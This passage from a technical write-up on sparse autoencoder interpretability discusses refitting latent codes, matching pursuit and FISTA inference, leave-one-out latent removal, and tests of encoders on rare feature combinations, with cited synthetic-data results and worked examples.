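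The spatial loss terms are probably not the main reason for these gains. In an ablation on synthetic data, a model that received the smooth and local parts of the activations separately, without these terms, beat the ordinary SAE in at least 98% of settings. Adding the terms improved on that model in 91–96% of settings at their weakest strength and in 64–79% at their strongest, depending on the measure. Spatial-SAE's encoder also uses the neighbouring patches, so some of the improvement may come from better inference. In any case, a latent's inactivity on one patch inside an active region is only weak evidence that the concept is missing there.

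### Refitting and recomputing a code

The quickest check is a least-squares refit of the encoder's active latents. Choi and colleagues do this by gradient descent from the existing values, keeping the coefficients nonnegative. If a latent's value drops to nearly zero, the other active latents already account for what it seemed to detect. If the value changes a lot but stays well above zero, shrinkage or interference strongly affected the original magnitude. A refit cannot add a latent that the encoder missed.

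To look for latents the encoder missed, one can subtract the decoder's offset from the activation vector and run nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit on the result, stopping when the code has as many latents as the encoder's. The number of latents in both codes, divided by the number in at least one, measures how well the supports agree. The simpler matching pursuit printed in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) allows negative coefficients, and when it picks the same atom twice, it overwrites the atom's coefficient instead of adding to it, as it should.

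Latents that appear in both the encoder's code and the pursuit code are the safest to interpret. A latent found only by the encoder may be a false activation, while the encoder may have missed a latent that only pursuit finds. But pursuit also makes mistakes, especially with related features that occur together. Nelson and colleagues add that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn determine a unique sparse code.

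Few studies report how often the two supports disagree on language-model activations. Zhang and colleagues cite *Which Sparse Code?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Carbo and Nalisnick that compares the effects of removing latents under different inference methods. The disagreement can be large on synthetic data, since only about half of the latents that Barin-Pacela and colleagues' TopK encoder activated were correct. Users will mostly have to measure the disagreement on their own SAE and texts.

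A recomputed code is only as good as its dictionary. Choi and colleagues ran FISTA on the frozen dictionaries of several SAEs, with these results:

| SAE and number of features | Similarity of atoms to true ones | MCC, encoder | MCC, FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK, 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

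The true atoms of a language model are unknown, but training a second SAE with a different random seed can help show which learned atoms are accurate. In the synthetic tests, the similarity between two runs' atoms had a correlation of 0.90 with their similarity to the true atoms. For codes, the correlation was 0.99. An atom with no close match in the second run is a poor basis for any code. A match is less conclusive because both runs can make the same mistake, such as absorption, since the same sparsity pressure acts on every run.

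Choi and colleagues' own method uses FISTA and refitting throughout training, and penalizes active atoms that are too similar. It recovered dictionaries and codes almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, with up to 12,288 features and a million inputs. This makes it more likely that a shortage of data caused dictionary learning with FISTA to fail on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' largest problems.

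### Removing latents one at a time

A reader of *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reached an F1 of 0.989 on SynthSAEBench using leave-one-out refinement, a rule that a group of Claude agents had found. The rule computes a score for each active latent from the residual, the atom and the activation, and sets the latent to zero if it was not contributing meaningfully to the reconstruction. One pass removed about a third of the active latents. The refinement can beat probes that use one projection per feature because the residual depends on all the active latents together.

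The reconstruction error itself supplies a test of this kind. If a latent has activation hᵢ and a unit-length atom dᵢ, and the residual is r, removing the latent changes the squared error by

hᵢ² + 2hᵢ(dᵢ·r).

A negative result means the reconstruction is better without the latent. For the input 2d₁ + d₂, the tied TopK encoder's code is (2, 0, 0, 1.73), with an error of 2. The code includes d₄, which is not in the input, and removing it lowers the error to 1. The test cannot restore d₂, which is in the input but missing from the code.

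It is best to refit the latents' values before testing whether any can be removed. Suppose the atoms for "Christmas" and "December" have a dot product of 0.8 and both features are present with strength 1. A tied encoder without offsets gives each latent a value of 1.8, so the reconstruction overshoots and removing either latent improves it. A single pass that tests both latents before deleting either would delete both. After a refit, each has its correct value of 1, and both stay because removing either would make the reconstruction worse.

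The reader had not tried the method on SAEBench, so the F1 of 0.989 says nothing yet about language models.

### Unfamiliar combinations

A trained encoder can rely on the fact that some features usually occur together, and ordinary test data will not reveal this. To test for it, a user can choose two properties that are each common but rarely appear in the same text, such as Christmas and summer heat. The user should judge how rarely they appear together from the texts, not from which latents fire together, because absorption can stop two latents from firing together even when their features both occur.

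The next step is to collect or write passages with both properties and compare how often the "Christmas" latent fires on them and on ordinary Christmas stories. If it fires less often on the new passages, running pursuit on the same activation vectors can help locate the fault. When pursuit selects the "Christmas" atom and the encoder does not, the encoder has probably missed a feature that the dictionary can represent. When neither selects it, the atom may be wrong, or the model may not represent Christmas in the usual way in these passages. A linear probe trained on ordinary Christmas stories cannot distinguish between these two explanations, since it can fail on the new combination for the same reason as the encoder. A probe trained on some of the new passages and tested on the rest is more informative.
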